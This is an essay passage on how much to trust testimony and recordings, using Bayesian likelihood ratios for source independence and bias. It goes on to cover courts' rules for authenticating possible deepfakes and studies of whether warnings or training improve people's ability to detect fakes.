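Suppose a source has a 50% chance of being reliable and otherwise answers "yes" or "no" at random, with equal probability. It will say "yes" with probability 0.75 if the claim is true and 0.25 if it is false, so a "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 3. A "yes" from a second, independent source of the same kind raises the ratio to 9. If the second source merely repeats the first, it would have said "yes" whether or not the claim was true, so the ratio stays at 3. Someone who gave the claim a 20% chance should move to 43% after one report and 69% after two independent ones, but should stay at 43% however many copies of the first she hears.

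Goldman proves the general point about copies. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A follower's agreement adds nothing, and he doesn't have to be a perfect follower for this to hold. If he repeats 40% of what the guru says, true or false, his agreement is still worthless. The agreement of a second speaker Y with a first speaker X helps only if

P(Y agrees | X says it and it is true) > P(Y agrees | X says it and it is false).

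Y can meet this condition by having seen the event himself, or by hearing X's story and checking it for flaws, as a careful editor does.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that agreement between people who depend on one another is not always worthless. Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, illustrates the objection with climate science. Most scientists who accept that the climate is changing have not analysed the data themselves, but their agreement still counts because they have good reasons for trusting the specialists who have. The example is persuasive, but it seems to satisfy Goldman's inequality, since scientists who choose their authorities well are less likely to go along with a false claim than with a true one. If an editor passes on 80% of a reporter's true stories and 20% of the false ones, her agreement has a ratio of 4. That raises the combined ratio from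 the reporter's 3 to 12, although she has seen nothing herself. Someone who shares every story has a ratio of 1, which leaves the reporter's ratio unchanged.

A second outlet's report adds evidence only if the outlet would have been less likely to publish it had the first outlet been wrong. Ten newspapers that print the same agency report count as one report, unless some of them would have held it back if it were false.

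Asking the same source twice gives a ratio of 5, between that of a copy and that of a second witness, because a reliable source will say "yes" to a true claim both times while a randomiser does so only a quarter of the time. Bovens and Hartmann found that asking one source twice can even be better than asking two sources. If a randomiser seldom says "yes" and the source was probably unreliable to begin with, a second "yes" from the same source is a strong sign that it isn't guessing, and the hearer gains more from learning this than from asking someone new.

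Their result assumes that unreliable sources give random answers, but a liar will repeat the same invented story. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, shows that varied sources regain their advantage when unreliable ones are systematically biased instead of random. When a witness may be lying, hearing them repeat their story therefore adds no independent evidence that it is true.

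### Interests and predictions

Bovens and Hartmann give an unreliable source a fixed probability of saying "yes", but that probability can be varied to reflect the source's interests. If an unreliable source wants people to believe a claim, it will say "yes" perhaps 90% of the time, and a "yes" has a ratio of only 2.1. If it does not want people to believe the claim, it will say "yes" perhaps 10% of the time, and the ratio is 11. The table shows how each kind of evidence changes the belief of someone who starts at 20%, when every source has a 50% chance of being reliable at the outset.

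| Evidence that the claim is true | Ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| One report from a source that wants people to believe it | 2.1 | 35% |
| One report from a neutral source | 3 | 43% |
| The same report and any number of copies | 3 | 43% |
| Reports from two independent neutral sources | 9 | 69% |
| One report from a source that would rather deny it | 11 | 73% |
| One report from a neutral source that has been right on five earlier yes-or-no questions | 65 | 94% |

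An admission against the speaker's own interest is stronger evidence than the word of two independent neutral witnesses. Alexander Butterfield's testimony about Nixon's tapes carried so much weight because he had worked for Nixon and gained nothing obvious by revealing them.

Goldman cites a 1999 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* as evidence that a source's interests matter in practice. The study compared research reports on new cancer drugs and found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organisations but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may have chosen to fund research on drugs that already looked promising. Still, a reader who knows only who funded a report should give far more weight to a company's unfavourable findings about its own drug than to its favourable ones.

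Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what people should do when every expert may be biased, or when they can't tell which ones are, and suggests that this is the usual situation. Part of the answer, as the table shows, is that a hearer doesn't need an unbiased source if she has two with opposite biases. If a government and its opponents both say that a protest took place, she can be confident that it did. But if they give very different figures for the size of the crowd, she still faces the problem Guerrero describes, because she can't tell whose figure to trust.

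The last row of the table comes from checking predictions. A reliable source gets every yes-or-no question right and a randomiser gets half right, so each correct answer doubles the odds that the source is reliable. Five correct answers turn odds of 1 to 1 into 32 to 1. Questions with more possible answers raise the odds faster. A randomiser naming one city out of fifty is right one time in fifty, so a single correct answer multiplies the odds by 50. Goldman similarly argues that the scientists who first landed a spacecraft on the Moon could not have succeeded by guesswork, because there were countless ways to fail.

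In the model, a single mistake proves that a source answers at random, which is too harsh for any real newspaper. If good sources are right 90% of the time, a mistake divides the odds by 5, which undoes nearly three correct answers. Online, a bigger problem is that people tend to hear about the lucky guessers. Among 1,000 accounts that guess at random, about 31 will get five yes-or-no questions right, and those are the accounts whose followers will tell others about them. A reader who believed beforehand that only 1 in 100 such accounts knows anything should give one with five correct answers a 24% chance of being reliable, not 97%. She does better to pick a source first and then track its later answers.

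### When a surprising claim damages the speaker

Hearers also judge speakers by what they say. If a source with a 50% chance of being reliable asserts something that the hearer thought 20% likely, the chance that the source is reliable falls to 29% in the model. It rises to 46% if a second independent source says the same thing, and to 58% if a third does. Three strangers who would each seem dubious alone can therefore make one another more credible by independently agreeing, even without recordings or prior reputations.

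By the same arithmetic, one person can gain credibility by posing as three strangers. A hearer who mistakes three accounts run by one person for independent witnesses will believe their claim with 87% confidence, when she should be at 43%. She will also trust each account more afterward, even though the person running them lied to her.

An unlikely report should not always count against the person who makes it. *Low prior probability and witness reliability* points out that any given number has a tiny prior probability of winning a fair lottery, yet it would be absurd to think less of a witness for reporting the winner. A witness who picked numbers at random would have been just as unlikely to name that one, so naming it is no sign of guessing. A report that the president has surrendered is different, because a liar is much more likely to make it than a reliable witness is. How tempting a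 claim is to invent is therefore a better guide for hearers than how improbable it is.

### Communities that discredit outsiders in advance

All of this assumes that the hearer starts with sensible opinions about who might be reliable. Nguyen describes communities whose members don't, and he distinguishes epistemic bubbles from echo chambers, which people often confuse. Members of an epistemic bubble don't hear other voices, perhaps only because they get their news from friends who think as they do. Members of an echo chamber hear other voices but have learned to distrust them. To belong, they must share certain core beliefs, including reasons to think that outsiders are dishonest, malicious or incompetent.

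Bubbles inflate confidence because members treat agreement that results from selection as evidence. In Nguyen's example, someone believes that the Paleo diet is best and chooses whom to trust on health by whether they agree. Their agreement is no evidence for the diet, even if each of them reached that view independently, because he chose them for holding it. A member who happens to meet a good argument from outside has no reason to dismiss it, so such a bubble is fragile.

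Nguyen's account of echo chambers draws on research by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella on the American talk-radio host Rush Limbaugh. Limbaugh constantly attacked the mainstream media and explained opposing views in ways that impugned the integrity of anyone who held them. Listeners who accepted this had a reason to discount criticism before they heard it. Nguyen concludes that showing such people contrary evidence may only confirm what they believe about its source, and that leaving the echo chamber may require them to rebuild their beliefs almost from scratch.

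Goldman's advice can mislead someone in an echo chamber. Suppose a host tells his audience, "The newspapers will deny this," and they do. His prediction appears to have succeeded, but by his account the newspapers would deny the claim if it were false and also if it were true but unwelcome to them, so their denial is about equally likely either way (a ratio of about 1). A listener who carefully tallies predictions will still count it as a success. When he checks for interests, he will find that outsiders have an interest in discrediting the host, because the host has told him so. Nguyen accordingly thinks that members can follow good practices and still go further astray, and that some, such as those who grew up in the echo chamber, are not fully responsible for their beliefs.

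The remaining way out is to check something that neither side controls. If a host predicts that the banks will close next month, a listener can go to a bank then and see whether it is open. Some claims can't be checked this way. In other work, Nguyen uses the term "cognitive island" for a field in which no empirical method can show whether a supposed expert really is one, and suggests morality and art as possible examples. An unrecorded private conversation between two people isn't a field of expertise, but it poses a similar problem because later events may never show who told the truth about it.

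### Trusting one's own side

Most people are not in echo chambers, but they do believe their own political side more readily. In a 2017 article on fake news, Rini argued that this can be reasonable. Many political claims mix fact with judgement, such as whether a politician's conduct was shameful or a policy unfair. If someone has thought about her values and believes they are right, she has a reason to think that people who share them judge such matters better. But in her article on deepfakes, Rini describes as troubling the role partisanship plays in how people receive testimony about fake news.

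Her argument is stronger for the value judgement than for the facts beneath it. Sharing someone's views on taxation is no evidence that he observes events accurately, though it may indicate which facts he thinks worth mentioning. Hearers can therefore reasonably rely on their own side to notice what they would care about, while still checking elsewhere whether it happened.

In this model, partisan trust can divide voters who hear the same testimony. Suppose that two voters both give a 50% chance to the claim that a minister took a bribe. One party's spokesman says that he did and the other party's says that he didn't. Each voter gives her own side's spokesman a 70% chance of being reliable and the other's a 30% chance. After hearing both statements, the voter whose party accuses the minister is at 75% and the other is at 25%. A recording that supports the claim with a likelihood ratio of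 50 would bring them to 99% and 94%, which is practically agreement. A recording with a ratio of 2 would leave them at 86% and 40%. Neither voter is stupid or dishonest. They disagree because they no longer have evidence strong enough to overcome a moderate difference in trust.

### When everyone relies on the same few institutions

Checking sources takes time, and in politics it yields little. Cavedon-Taylor (2025) argues in *Deepfakes and Democracy* that spin, broken promises and lies have made competent and sincere political testimony hard to find. Because identifying it takes so much time and effort, it can be rational for a voter to remain ignorant. He uses this to explain why deepfakes seem to have had so little effect on elections. In his view, they add to political information that was already very unreliable.

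He then concludes that deepfakes are a reason, though perhaps not a decisive one, against reforms that would make politics more truthful, because if voters came to expect accuracy, fakes would fool them more easily. This seems to follow only if voters trusted all sources more. If they came to trust particular sources with good records and continued to doubt anonymous clips, a faker would gain little.

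Voters who can't check everything will use shortcuts, and trusting a large news organisation is an obvious one. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, a survey of online news users in 48 markets, asked where people would go to check something they suspected was false. The most common answer was a news source they trusted, followed by official sources such as government websites, though fewer than half chose either one. Younger people were more likely than older ones to say they would turn to social media or an AI chatbot. These answers are weak evidence of what people do while scrolling, and someone in an echo chamber would be as likely as anyone else to answer "a source I trust".

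It would still help if most people chose trustworthy sources, because large organisations can afford to send someone to look. Harris notes that news outlets employ fact-checkers and editors partly because inaccuracy costs them money in the long run. But the public may end up with fewer independent checks than it thinks. If five outlets each verify a story independently with a likelihood ratio of 9, their combined ratio is 59,049. If all five rely on one verification desk, it is only 9. As checking becomes more expensive, more outlets have a reason to share a desk, and readers will still see five outlets reporting the story.

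Concentrating trust in a few institutions also makes them worth capturing. A government that wants to suppress footage of a massacre can do so more easily if only two organisations can convince the public that it is real. Newer outlets suffer too, because they can build a record only if people pay attention to them before they have one. Rivalry between outlets is probably the best protection. A newspaper that would gain readers by exposing a competitor's mistake has its own reason to check the competitor's reporting, provided that its staff can examine the evidence.

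### Who loses when credibility rests on the source

When credibility rests on the source, people who are believed less because of prejudice are at a disadvantage. Miranda Fricker calls such disbelief testimonial injustice in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). Her main example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury in Alabama convicts Tom Robinson, a Black man, of rape. The evidence shows that he could hardly have done it, but the jurors cannot bring themselves to believe him over a white woman. Fricker thinks their disbelief wrongs him as a person who knows things, in addition to the harm of the prison sentence.

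In the model, prejudice lowers the hearer's estimate of how likely the speaker is to be reliable. Suppose a witness deserves 50% and a prejudiced hearer gives her 10%. Her report then has a ratio of 1.2 instead of 3. It would take six independent witnesses like her to move the hearer as far as one witness judged fairly. Goldman's methods offer limited help, because prejudice also shapes the evidence they use. People who have been shut out of universities and newspapers have fewer qualifications to show and fewer colleagues who can vouch for them.

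Recordings let such witnesses be believed whatever the hearer thought of them. In April 2015 Michael Slager, a police officer in North Charleston, South Carolina, shot and killed Walter Scott, a Black man who had run from a traffic stop. Slager said that Scott had taken his Taser and that he had feared for his life. Feidin Santana, who was walking to work, filmed the shooting on his phone, and his video showed Slager firing eight times as Scott ran away. Prosecutors charged Slager with murder after seeing it, and he later pleaded guilty to a federal civil rights offence. Without the video, Santana would have been one passer-by contradicting a police officer. The Japanese reporter who recorded Junichi Fukuda was in a similar position.

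If a recording is only as credible as the person who presents it, the hearer's opinion of that person matters again. A prejudiced hearer can dismiss Santana's video by saying that anyone can make a video nowadays, which might embarrass her less than calling Santana a liar. The hearer may not notice that she says this more often about some people's videos than about others'.

A hearer who is equally cautious about every unknown witness commits no testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense, because her caution doesn't come from prejudice. It still favours the officer, though. Fricker's remedy is for hearers to notice their prejudices and correct for them by giving the speaker more credit. This helps against prejudice but doesn't give an unknown witness a reputation.

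Unknown witnesses are more likely to be believed when hearers judge their accounts by details that others can check. Santana's video showed a particular park, an identifiable officer and a man shot from behind, and the wounds in Scott's back matched it. A forger would have had to know where the bullets struck. A beating that leaves no marks, in a street without other cameras, offers far less to compare. The witness's best hope is then that hearers ask what evidence the police force could produce if her clip were false. It could usually release the officer's duty records, radio calls and body camera footage within a day. If the force has these and withholds them, that is evidence for the witness, because the force has the strongest interest in proving her wrong.

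## How courts decide whether to rely on a recording

Courts have had to decide how far to rely on recordings since the nineteenth century. They can usually make someone answer questions about where a recording came from. In an American jury trial, the judge decides whether the jurors may see or hear a recording, and the jurors then decide how much weight to give it, if any. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low bar for the judge's decision. The side offering the recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what that side claims.

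### Two theories of photographic evidence

Judges at first disagreed about what kind of evidence a photograph was. In 1881 New York's highest court compared photographers to portrait painters, whose pictures could help a jury if a witness swore the likeness was good. A year later the Supreme Court of Georgia approved the use of a photograph of a dead man's cut throat, and could not conceive of "a more impartial and truthful witness than the sun".

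New York's view won, and lawyers call it the theory of pictorial testimony. A witness who saw the scene swears that the picture shows it fairly and accurately, and the picture illustrates her words as a diagram would. Strictly speaking, only her testimony is evidence, so jurors usually may not take the picture into deliberations. Diamantis and colleagues point out that a staged photograph would serve as well as a candid one. Under this theory, Bambridge's photograph of Looty would have had the same standing in court as Keyl's painting.

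*Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence* (Cheng, 2026) draws on a history by the legal scholar Jennifer Mnookin to explain this odd arrangement. Judges feared that photographs would be convincing enough to take over the jury's job, and they disliked evidence that seemed to prove itself without a witness. They already had rules for diagrams, and treating photographs as diagrams made the new technology manageable. Cheng, who teaches law at Vanderbilt University, thinks the theory got things backwards and that in practice people believed the witness because the photograph agreed with her.

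Surveillance cameras made the theory unworkable in some cases. In a bank robbery case that reached a federal appeals court in 1976, the camera started only after the staff were locked in the vault, so none of them could swear that the film matched what they had seen. The court accepted the film anyway, because government witnesses who had not been at the robbery explained how the camera worked, who had handled the film and how the laboratory had developed it. Under this "silent witness" theory, a recording is evidence of what it shows if someone establishes that a reliable process produced it. Hopkins's account of film photography has a similar condition, but a court wants a person to confirm that the process took place. Both theories therefore require a person to vouch for either the scene or the process that produced the recording.

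Some recordings fit neither theory well. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes *State v. Amyda*, an Iowa Supreme Court case. A woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She could not compare it with her memory, and the police never found the device that recorded it. But she recognised her bedroom, her clothes, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. The court held that her testimony about these details was enough to put the video before the jury, and upheld the conviction. As with Santana's video of the shooting of Walter Scott, much of the support for the recording came from details that someone could check.

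### Whether jurors will adjust on their own

Cheng argues that deepfakes call for no new rules of evidence. In his model, jurors begin with a base rate, a rough sense of how often things of a given kind are genuine. People accept banknotes without inspecting them because forging one is difficult and risky, but they are warier of a witness with something to gain, because anyone can lie. Base rates change with technology. Printed letterhead was harder to forge than handwriting until cheap colour printing made it easier. Recordings have had a high base rate because good fakes took skill and time.

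As faking gets easier, Cheng expects jurors to trust recordings less and to rely instead on whoever presents them. In the extreme case, a picture would have no value as evidence without "a human being's credit to support it", as the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore put it in 1904. Courts would then go back to pictorial testimony in earnest. If signed recordings or detectors turn out to work, recordings would keep some credibility of their own. Cheng thinks the existing rules can handle either outcome.

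The model assumes that jurors' sense of how often recordings are fake will follow the real rate. But jurors have almost no experience of how often litigants forge exhibits, which is the rate that matters in court, and they see many fakes on their phones. Suppose 1 in 200 recordings offered at trials is fake, but a juror expects 1 in 5. She starts with odds of 4 to 1 that an exhibit is genuine, instead of 199 to 1, so she needs other evidence about 50 times as strong to reach the confidence she ought to have.

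Cheng accepts that jurors who know little about deepfakes may for a while make the opposite mistake and trust recordings too much. He replies that jurors also overrate eyewitnesses, and that courts usually cope through cross-examination, expert witnesses and occasionally a warning from the judge. The comparison partly weakens his argument, because people have had eyewitnesses for as long as they have had trials and still overrate them, which shows that a mistaken base rate does not always correct itself.

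Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a forthcoming article by Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier. They observe that the federal rules leave authenticity to human judgement, which presumes that judges and jurors can tell genuine from synthetic media, or at least recognise the limits of their judgement. Cheng's jurors judge the source, so they don't need to be good at spotting fakes, but they do need to know that they are bad at it. In Xue's experiment, the viewers who did worst were nearly as certain as those who did best.

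### Making someone answer for the recording

Diamantis and colleagues reach a conclusion close to Cheng's by looking at how courts have dealt with liars. In the eleventh century, courts often relied on God to expose them. An accused man might have to carry a hot iron for nine paces, and the court took infected burns three days later as proof that he had lied. After the church withdrew its support for such ordeals in 1215, courts came to rely on keeping likely liars away from the jury. Criminal defendants, both sides in a civil lawsuit, their spouses, convicts and atheists could not testify. Legislatures began to repeal these competency rules in the 1840s, and almost anyone can now testify.

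Courts rely on testimony even though people can tell lies from truths only about 54% of the time. If people are equally accurate on lies and truths, a juror's impression that a witness looks honest multiplies the odds that she is telling the truth by only about 1.2, which is even less than the factor of 1.6 for viewers who thought a clip looked real. Courts can still use testimony because jurors learn much more than how a witness looks. Opposing lawyers question her and check her story against documents, other witnesses and her own interests.

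Diamantis and colleagues want someone to swear in court to where a recording came from, produce the device if possible and answer questions. In their example, a woman who accidentally filmed a car crash while filming her dog does this. They also discuss a recorded confession. Jurors could once be satisfied by comparing the voice on the recording with the defendant's. If voices are easy to clone, that comparison may not persuade them, and the prosecution will have to explain who made the recording and what has happened to the file since. Diamantis and colleagues expect opposing lawyers to force such explanations without any change in the rules.

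They see little use in banning deepfakes to protect trials. Anyone who knowingly presents a fake in court already needs someone to lie under oath, so another penalty would add little, and nobody could enforce a ban on fakes that nobody can detect. They admit that prosecutors seldom enforce perjury laws either. They also reject excluding every recording that someone could have faked. That would go further than even the harshest competency rules, which never barred all witnesses. They would limit any exclusion to recordings from people with a plausible motive to lie.

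Even that limit would exclude too much, because the person who records an offence is often its victim, and victims nearly always have an interest in the outcome, as the Japanese reporter who recorded Junichi Fukuda did. The remedy works best when a neutral bystander still has the file on her phone, and worst when only the two sides in the case were present. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) mentions a Virginia state judge who called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images. If a husband plays a recording of his wife threatening him and she says he cloned her voice, both are under oath and both have reasons to lie.

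Questioning can also come too late, because defence lawyers cannot cross-examine anyone before a grand jury issues an indictment. Brinsa describes a federal case in Texas in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated recordings that were convincing enough to get an innocent person indicted. The government later dropped the case, but the truth came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstructing justice. Nobody has established that AI made the recordings.

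### Proposals to keep more recordings from juries

Other scholars doubt that questioning witnesses is enough, partly because jurors find it hard to forget a video once they have seen it. Under Rule 403, a judge may now exclude evidence if its value as proof is much smaller than the danger of unfair prejudice, which means swaying jurors for bad reasons. *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI Generated Evidence* (Grossman and Grimm, 2025) proposes a stricter test for recordings that may be fake, in which the side offering the recording would have to show that its value as proof outweighs that danger.

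Rebecca Delfino would have the judge decide whether a recording is more likely than not genuine, and then tell jurors to weigh it without questioning its authenticity. She argues in Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* that studies are beginning to show that jurors can't really detect deepfakes. John LaMonaca would require other evidence that supports the recording. *Deepfakes in Court* (2025) proposes working within the existing rules. Judges would hold a hearing well before the trial and consider how much harm the recording would do if it were fake before leaving a dispute about it to the jury.

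Some of these proposals are more similar than they look. Suppose a fake would do as much harm in a trial as a genuine recording would do good. The value of a recording then outweighs the danger when it is more than 50% likely to be genuine, which is also Delfino's standard. If a judge reads "substantially" in the present Rule 403 as "three times", she would exclude the recording only if it were less than 25% likely to be genuine. The table shows what would happen to a recording that the judge thinks is 40% likely to be genuine.

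| Approach | Test | Whether the jury sees the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Present rules | A reasonable jury could find it genuine, and prejudice does not substantially outweigh its value | Probably |
| Grossman and Grimm | Its value outweighs the prejudice | No |
| Delfino | The judge finds it more likely than not genuine | No |
| LaMonaca | Other evidence supports it | Only with corroboration |

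Delfino's instruction to the jurors is the most troubling part of these proposals. Suppose a judge thinks that a recorded confession is 60% likely to be genuine. Jurors who obey the instruction will treat it as certainly genuine, and they may convict although there is a reasonable doubt about whether the defendant ever spoke the words. Judges have no obvious advantage over jurors in spotting fakes by eye, but they can hear from experts before any juror has seen the clip. A pretrial hearing makes this possible without the instruction. LaMonaca's rule would cause little difficulty in a bank robbery case, but it would exclude many recordings of private conversations, because there is often no other evidence of what was said.

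### The federal rules at the end of 2026

None of these proposals has become a federal rule. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, reported in May that Rule 901 needed no amendment for now. One of its reasons was a survey of federal judges by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency. According to Brinsa, 931 judges replied, 45% of those surveyed, and only fifteen said that anyone had challenged a recording in their court as a deepfake. Starling Lab (2026), a research group at Stanford, adds that five of the fifteen thought the rules might need to change. It also summarises a talk in which the legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn concluded that courts shouldn't raise the standard for admitting recordings when it is unclear what that would prevent.

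The survey is good evidence that few litigants allege deepfakes in federal court, but much weaker evidence that few deepfakes reach it, because nobody challenges a fake they don't suspect. The committee learned of the Texas case only because a judge mentioned it in a reply to the survey.

The committee has nevertheless drafted a Rule 901(c) to hold in reserve. It would work in two steps:

1. The side that calls a recording an AI fabrication must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it is one.
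2. If it does, the side offering the recording must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not genuine.

According to the draft's explanatory note, the word of a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily be enough at the second step, because the witness may mistake a deepfake for a real recording. This would be a sharp change from pictorial testimony, for which the court required only the witness's word. The risk of such a mistake is also a reason to prefer a witness who made the recording or kept the file over one who only remembers the event, since someone who attended a meeting may not notice that one sentence in a recording of it has been changed.

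Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's texts, has suggested eight kinds of fact that could satisfy the first step, including missing data about the file's origin, gaps in the record of who held it, and independent evidence that contradicts the recording. Brinsa points out that at most two of the eight concern anything a person could see or hear in the recording.

In October 2026 the committee held a panel on deepfakes in Boston. Brinsa reports that Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told the committee she did not expect any scientific method to detect AI images in future. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that Meta also warned of the challenge to courts. But Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider effort to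 write rules for AI. That effort also includes a proposed Rule 707 on evidence acknowledged to be AI-generated, which Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) puts more than three years from taking effect. For now, federal judges decide disputes about deepfakes under the existing Rule 901.

### The deepfake defence

Courts already do something like the first step of the draft rule. Lawyers call an attempt to discredit a recording by saying it could be AI-generated the deepfake defence. Defendants in Illinois in 2020 and in *Amyda* in 2026 made this argument, and each court answered that the existence of the technology was not evidence that anyone had tampered with the recording in question. An appeals court in Virginia took the same view in 2023. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, reports that an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes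 exist and are improving, but rejected unsupported claims about police body camera footage.

Courts have also ruled against lawyers who tried to raise general doubt in front of a jury. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let the defence demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing linked the demonstration to the messages in the case. In 2021 a federal court in New York overturned a verdict after a lawyer told jurors, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

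Courts are right to give almost no weight to an unsupported allegation that a recording is fake. A guilty defendant would say "deepfake" at least as readily as an innocent one, so the allegation has a likelihood ratio of about 1, meaning it barely changes the probability that the recording is genuine. Proof that the defendant was in hospital when he was supposedly filmed deserves much more weight.

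This approach is hardest on a person framed with a flawless fake of a private conversation. He may have no alibi and no trace of editing to point to. He can swear that he never said the words, but the draft rule doesn't make clear whether a sworn denial is enough to require an inquiry. If it is, a guilty defendant who is willing to lie can require one too, but if it isn't, better fakes will be harder to challenge. A defendant who testifies at a criminal trial to deny the words also gives up his right to stay silent.

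### What mock jurors wanted to know

*Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence*, by Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht, describes a mock trial that the TRUE project at Swansea University held in September 2023. The researchers filmed a fictional criminal trial in which the evidence included a real video of an airstrike in Yemen. They showed the trial to mock jurors, transcribed the jurors' deliberations and analysed the language.

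The jurors generally accepted the video as authentic because they found the expert who had testified about it credible. They talked mostly about whether the evidence proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and deepfakes were not central to their discussion. They still had doubts about relying on the video because the person who made it was not available to testify.

The jurors seem to have wanted to hear from the person who filmed the video. An expert on the file can say whether anyone has edited it, but only the person who filmed it can say where she was standing, what happened before she started recording and why she stopped. This fits Cheng's view that credibility comes from the person who presents a recording. But these jurors wanted a witness even though they were not much worried about fakes, which suggests that people relied on sources before deepfakes gave them a new reason to, as Harris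 argues. This was one mock trial with one video, held before generators became as good as they are now, so jurors today might well talk about deepfakes more.

Someone who records an airstrike may be dead, in hiding or unable to travel by the time of the trial. Under the silent witness theory, a court can still admit the video without that person's testimony, but jurors may discount it. Jenkins and colleagues advise investigators to document how they obtained and handled each recording. An investigator can then testify about those steps, but not about what happened outside the frame.

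### What viewers lack and courts cannot supply

Diamantis and colleagues think that viewers can learn to judge videos as jurors judge witnesses, by looking at the context. This is good advice, but viewers lack most of the safeguards that make it work in court. Whoever posted the surrender clip was not under oath, nobody could make him hand over the original file, and no opposing lawyer had weeks to look for flaws in his story. A rival newspaper sometimes looks for such flaws, but only in the few clips that interest it.

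Jurors also have to reach a decision, while an ordinary viewer who is unsure about a clip can leave the question open. Jurors can't wait a month for more evidence, so the law specifies what they must do if they are unsure. In a criminal trial they must acquit, even if they think the defendant is probably guilty.

Court rulings are an uncertain guide for the public to whether a recording is genuine. A judge who admits a recording under Rule 901 has decided only that a reasonable jury could find it genuine. A judge may exclude even a genuine recording because it would inflame the jurors. A headline saying that a court rejected a deepfake claim may mean only that the defendant offered no evidence for it.

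Cheng himself worries that if proof depends on trust, members of groups that jurors distrust will struggle to be believed. Doctors and scientists can face the same problem when jurors distrust experts. He thinks a society so polarised that jurors cannot agree on whom to trust is a far greater danger to the courts than deepfakes, and that no rule of evidence can fix it.

Deepfakes make jurors' disagreements about a witness's credibility matter more. Cheng notes that distrust of police testimony led to the widespread use of body cameras, which let people who distrusted officers rely on footage instead. Suppose a police witness vouches for body-camera footage. One juror trusts the police, so the testimony multiplies her odds that the footage is genuine by 10. Another distrusts them, so it multiplies hers by only 1.5. When fakes were rare, both might have started at odds of 99 to 1 and ended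 above 99% confident, so the second juror's distrust would not have affected her verdict. If the first still starts at 99 to 1, but the second now thinks the police fake a third of such footage because faking is easy, the first ends at 99.9% and the second at 75%.

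## Whether awareness of fakes makes people careful or distrustful of everything

Harris advises people to judge recordings by their source. This works only if most people become selective as they learn about deepfakes, like a juror who stops believing police footage but still believes a bystander's phone video. Rini fears that they will instead come to doubt every recording, including the genuine ones. In either case, people will call more recordings fake than they used to, so a rise in suspicion does not by itself show who is right.

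### Sharper judgement or more suspicion

Suppose a viewer sees 100 fakes and 100 genuine clips, and calls 60 of the fakes (hits) and 20 of the genuine clips (false alarms) fake. After she reads an article about deepfakes, her hits rise to 75. If her false alarms fall to 10, she has learned to tell the two apart better. If they rise to 33, she has learned almost nothing and is only readier to say "fake", since she now gets 142 clips right instead of 140. An experiment that tested her only on fakes would show the same improvement in both cases.

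Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such judgements, separates the two changes. Let H be the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, and let Z turn a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F), and c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)].

d′ measures how well a person tells fakes from genuine recordings. c measures which answer she leans towards, with positive values meaning "real" and negative values meaning "fake". The viewer starts with a d′ of 1.1. If she ends with 75 hits and 10 false alarms, d′ rises to almost 2. If she ends with 75 hits and 33 false alarms, d′ stays at 1.1 while c falls from 0.3 to −0.1. Harris's argument depends on d′ rising, or at least on people directing their suspicion at the right sources. Rini fears that c will fall and d′ will not rise.

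Early experiments gave her some support. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 people in Britain a deepfake in which Barack Obama seems to insult Donald Trump. The full video reveals that the voice is the comedian Jordan Peele's, but some participants saw only excerpts without this reveal. More of them were unsure whether the clip was real than were fooled by it. A little over a third were unsure, compared with a little over a quarter of those who saw the whole video. People who were unsure also trusted news on social media less. Ching and colleagues count this as evidence that deepfakes can make people mistrust genuine information. But a careful person would also trust news on social media less, and the result does not show that anyone lost trust in newspapers or broadcasters.

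Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) found something closer to what Rini fears. In two survey experiments, they warned some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warnings made people more likely to call any video fake, including real ones, and did not help them spot manipulated videos.

### What training changes

Training might do better than a warning, because it tells people what to look for. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, compared five short lessons in an online experiment with 1,200 Americans. One group read tips about common errors in AI images, such as extra fingers or impossible shadows. A second read the same tips with an example picture for each. A third played a game of finding the errors, a fourth judged ten pictures and learned after each whether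 they were right, and a fifth read how image generators work. Everyone, including a control group with no lesson, then judged 15 pictures, ten of them fake.

For *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) trained 32 US government analysts. In a 30-minute talk, an expert showed them 50 AI images and seven real photographs with ordinary flaws, so they would not treat every flaw as a sign of AI. Each analyst judged 40 pictures before the talk and 40 others after it.

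| Group | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults, no lesson | 61% | 16% | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| American adults, written tips | 69% | 17% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| American adults, tips with example pictures | 74% | 20% | 1.5 | 0.1 |
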